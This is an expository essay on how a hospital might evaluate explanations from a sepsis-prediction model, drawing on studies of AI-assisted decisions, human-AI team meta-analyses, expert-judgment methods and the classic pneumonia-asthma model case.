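A hospital may care more about whether its sepsis model helps doctors make better decisions than about how the model works. Evaluators can test whether an explanation helps by giving some people an AI's answer with the explanation, giving others the answer alone, and comparing their decisions. The result depends on how people use the explanation rather than whether they like it.

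### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several kinds of help on two tasks. In one, students chose the missing panel in a visual pattern. In the other, they answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each student got ten hard questions along with an AI's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Twenty students received each kind of help. These are the main results, with the 57.0% calculated from the other two figures in its row:

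| Task | Help besides the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
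| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students with written explanations corrected 13 of the AI's 80 errors (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for students who saw probabilities. This is limited evidence against explanations, because the difference across the groups was not statistically significant (p = .055) and the errors came from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations for one group, while a network trained on such puzzles supplied the answers and probabilities for the other. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

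The pattern reversed on the LSAT, where ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students significantly more than anything else, including explanations written by experts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual problems. The probabilities were also less informative here, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The participants were students, so doctors might respond differently, but an explanation that matches what an expert would write is not necessarily the most useful one.

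Which kind of help is best also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right a fraction *a* of the time, then:

overall accuracy = a × agreement + (1 − a) × recovery

Here agreement is how often people accept a right answer, and recovery is how often they correct a wrong one. On the puzzles, the AI was right 60% of the time (*a* = 0.6), and students did slightly better with probabilities than with written explanations. If students behaved the same way with a better AI, they would do better with explanations once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. At 90%, students with explanations would be right 77% of the time and students with probabilities 72%. But the students with explanations would still miss most of the AI's errors, and both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every answer. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend looking separately at how people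 respond to right and wrong answers.

People may also feel that an explanation helped them when it did not. In another experiment by the same researchers, 27 students solved puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

Studies of doctors have had similar results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Their accuracy was 88.5% when they also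 saw a heat map, but the 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Evaluators can also plant a fault and see whether explanations help people find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend networks that identified dog breeds. Some of the networks relied on a signal the researchers had planted in the training photographs. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), people who saw no explanations gave the faulty networks a median rating of 4. Among people who didn't know about possible planted signals, three kinds of explanation each lowered the median only to 3, the midpoint of the scale.

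When the researchers warned people about the signals, only one method, TCAV, led them to reject the faulty networks, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user specifies, so the user has to suspect the right concept first. In a separate test, heat maps often highlighted a planted mark even when the network didn't rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes expertise in the subject.

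### When people and AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Whether people received explanations made no significant difference.

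The combination tended to succeed when people alone were better than the AI. In experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, doctors may become less able to correct AI systems as those systems overtake them, regardless of what the systems display.

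Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their evidence to cover generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

This time, studies that gave people explanations showed larger improvements over people working alone. The result is exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in several ways. It also doesn't show that the explanations helped people beat the AI. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors probably remain in the data.

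One reason for the poor results may be that participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case. They again compared each combination with the better of the person and the AI:

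| Participants received | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and the right answers | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations only | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The favourable figure comes from just 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study in the set compared people who received the right answers with otherwise similar people who didn't, so other differences between the studies could explain the figure. Still, the pattern fits the research on expert intuition, which also stresses feedback. A hospital could give its doctors feedback by telling them which past alerts turned out to be sepsis.

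### Useful without being faithful

An explanation can improve decisions even if it has no connection with the model. The expert-written explanations in the LSAT experiment came from a 2021 study, so they couldn't describe how ChatGPT-5 had reached its answers. A student could still use them to work out whether an answer was right. A sepsis screen could remind doctors to repeat the blood pressure reading and look for a source of infection. The reminder might help them dismiss false alarms from any model, including one that relied entirely on antibiotic orders.

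A faithful explanation can also be useless if it is too complicated to use at a bedside or tells the doctor nothing new. It can even do harm if sensible reasons persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer.

The hospital therefore has to decide what it wants explanations for. If it only wants better decisions, and a trial shows that the reminder improves them, it can use the reminder as long as the screen doesn't present it as the model's reasoning. But the reminder won't help a developer who needs to know why the model fails at another hospital. Relying on an unfaithful explanation is also risky. Doctors may learn to catch the model's errors because the explanation happens to look odd when the model is wrong, but a software update could end that coincidence without warning.

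### Why specialists want their own criteria

Havaldar and colleagues give a good reason for consulting experts anyway. The people who use AI in surgery or astronomy are often specialists, and they need explanations that refer to the criteria they use in practice. For example, a language model might predict sepsis correctly from a patient's demeanour. Its explanation could be coherent and faithful, but a doctor would still object, because demeanour is a much less direct sign of sepsis than age or temperature.

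This argument combines doctors' need for explanations in terms they can check with their wish for a model that uses cues medicine supports. The explanation "The model relied on which ward the patient was in" is clear to a doctor even though medicine doesn't support the cue, so a low score for expert alignment should count against the model, not the explanation.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, go further and argue that expert judgment is irreplaceable in some evaluations. They work at Forum AI, which builds such evaluations. Online workers can label simple images, but they can't reliably judge whether medical advice is appropriate. Asking two language models doesn't solve this, because they could agree with each other and both differ from a specialist. Goldfarb and colleagues accept research showing that simple formulas often beat unaided experts.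 They conclude that expertise is most dependable when turned into explicit procedures, which is a fair reading of that research.

They tried their approach on AI reporting of the news. Senior experts helped write standards, and then pairs of other experts applied them without seeing each other's answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 for classifying sources and 0.72 for judging whether a response was neutral, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An AI judge built on the experts' standards largely agreed with the experts about which sources were problematic, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Two judges that AI coding agents built from a brief description of the task scored 0.03 and 0.30.

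That comparison shows that the standards contain information about experts' opinions that a capable AI didn't work out for itself. It can't show the opinions are right, because the experts' labels were also the reference answers. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a different panel might have set different standards. They also consider clear feedback important for expertise, but people who judge neutrality don't get it, since no later event proves a news summary neutral. Their case is more convincing in medicine, where doctors know things about patients and treatment that a model's developers usually don't.

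### The pneumonia model

A well-known medical example shows the value of that knowledge. In the mid-1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, made of readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needed medical training to be suspicious of the model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. But when the team asked doctors about it, they said the pattern was probably real and explained why. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This care was so effective that they died less often than other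 pneumonia patients. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it could deny asthmatics the treatment that had made them look safe.

A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care and predicting a low risk for them was correct. The prediction would become wrong only when the hospital acted on it. Doctors could see this because they knew how the data was produced. Spotting such a problem is a different skill from predicting who will die.

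The team decided not to use the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way to find out what similar patterns it had learned.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a model that was both accurate and readable. They used records of 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each. The model adds up a separate score for each input:

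log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a graph that anyone can inspect, and ten further terms cover pairs of inputs. The graphs are the model's own calculation, so they describe it faithfully. Being readable did not make the model less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a standard method that is much harder to read.

The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. To see what this could do, suppose a patient's other terms add up to −1.5, which is a risk of about 18%, and the hospital admits anyone above 15%. If asthma contributes −0.3, the total falls to −1.8, the risk becomes 14%, and the patient goes home. (These numbers are invented.)

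The graphs also showed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

An expert can correct the model by setting the asthma term to zero. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) calls this a conservative edit, since the model should arguably give asthmatics a higher risk than average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes instead adding an input that reflects the care patients received and retraining the model. The asthma term would then probably show an increased risk. Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data, presumably because related inputs could then have the same effect without anyone noticing.

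Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. Caruana notes that an insurer estimating how many patients will survive should keep it, because asthmatics die less often under current care.

The doctors in this case used an explanation already known to be faithful to judge the model, so when they objected to the asthma term, the fault had to be in the model or the data. Scoring the explanation by its agreement with doctors would have penalised the asthma graph, as it would the heat maps that exposed the side markers on X-rays.

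Experts were less helpful with finer details. Medical experts in the original project had divided age into ranges such as 18–39 and 40–54. When Caruana and colleagues used the experts' ranges for age and the other continuous inputs, the new model's AUC fell by about 0.01. The age graph also has an odd jump in risk at about 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be a chance feature of the data. Experts can't tell which from medical knowledge alone, and Caruana and colleagues suggest training the model on another sample to see whether the jump persists.

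### An evaluation plan for a sepsis model

Suppose a hospital wants to evaluate its sepsis model and the three reasons shown beside each alert. Engineers could begin without doctors by writing down exactly what the list of reasons is supposed to mean, for example that replacing the three listed values with typical ones lowers the predicted risk more than replacing any other three. They would then test this on the model and use planted cases to measure how often the test passes a wrong list. If the lists fail, the hospital should replace the explanation method before asking doctors about anything.

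The engineers would then draw up about 20 cues for physicians to judge. Each entry would state whether the cue raises or lowers the predicted risk, and some entries would be cues that the model barely uses, so that physicians couldn't assume every cue on the form mattered to it. The physicians would know that the alert is meant to warn staff before they suspect sepsis. They would not know how accurate the model is, because a high figure might persuade them that a strange cue must be sound. Working alone, each would answer three questions about every cue:

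- Is there a medical reason for it, apart from what staff have already noticed?
- Would it mean the same thing at another hospital, or after a change in routine?
- Could patients come to harm if staff acted on it?

Their answers might look like this:

| Cue and its effect in the model | Medical reason | Stable | Safe to act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| High procalcitonin raises risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
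| Antibiotic order raises risk | No, it reflects staff's suspicion | No, ordering habits change | No, it misses patients nobody suspects |
| Recent chemotherapy lowers risk | No, it weakens the immune system | Only while these patients get early treatment | No, it could delay treatment |
| High blood sugar raises risk | Disputed, it may only indicate diabetes | Disputed | Yes, with other signs |

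The chemotherapy entry is the asthma problem again. The form doesn't ask physicians to rank the cues, because their rankings are less dependable.

The hospital should report how far the physicians agree before it combines their answers. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between them with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

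Suppose two physicians say whether each of 20 cues has a medical reason. They both say yes to 11, both say no to six, and disagree about three. The observed disagreement is 3/20, or 0.15, and the expected disagreement is 0.48, which gives an alpha of 0.69. This just passes the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues use. But if one physician changed a yes to no on one of the 11 cues, alpha would fall to 0.59. Twenty cues and two physicians are therefore too few for a firm conclusion, and the hospital should publish the individual disagreements as well as the overall figure.

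To test the explanations, physicians would predict what the model does instead of approving its reasons. They would study a set of past alerts, then look at new records without explanations and say whether a particular change, such as removing an antibiotic order, would switch the alert on or off. Karvonen and colleagues offer a useful way to choose the questions. They counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. The edits with no effect had seemed promising enough to test, so a predictor couldn't dismiss them as absurd. The hospital could likewise include changes that any doctor would expect to matter but that don't affect the alert.

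In this test, three groups of physicians would see the same past alerts, one group with no explanations, one with the real explanations, and one with explanations whose reasons had been shuffled. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which researchers gave clinicians shuffled explanations without telling them. Experts had first made sure that none of the shuffled reasons happened to fit a rare but plausible case. If physicians got 24 of 40 predictions right without explanations, 25 with shuffled ones and 34 with real ones, the content of the explanations would be helping them. If the shuffled explanations also produced 34, the improvement would have come from something else, such as physicians paying closer attention.

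The hospital could measure usefulness separately on past patients whose outcomes it knows, so that nobody's care depends on the experiment. It would compare the alert alone, the alert with a probability, and the alert with reasons. For each, it would report how often physicians accepted correct alerts and rejected wrong ones. Some physicians should also learn the outcome after each case, since this feedback may determine whether explanations help.

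To investigate a disputed cue such as blood sugar, the engineers could use another hospital's records to check whether high blood sugar still predicts sepsis in patients without diabetes, rather than ask more physicians for their opinions. Chemotherapy needs more care, because relying on ordinary outcome records would repeat the asthma mistake. The engineers would have to compare patients who received similar treatment at similar times, and there may not be enough of them. If the data can't settle a dispute, the hospital could retrain the model without the cue and measure how much accuracy it loses. The hospital could easily drop the cue if the loss is small, but a large loss would be a reason to collect better data before using the model on patients.
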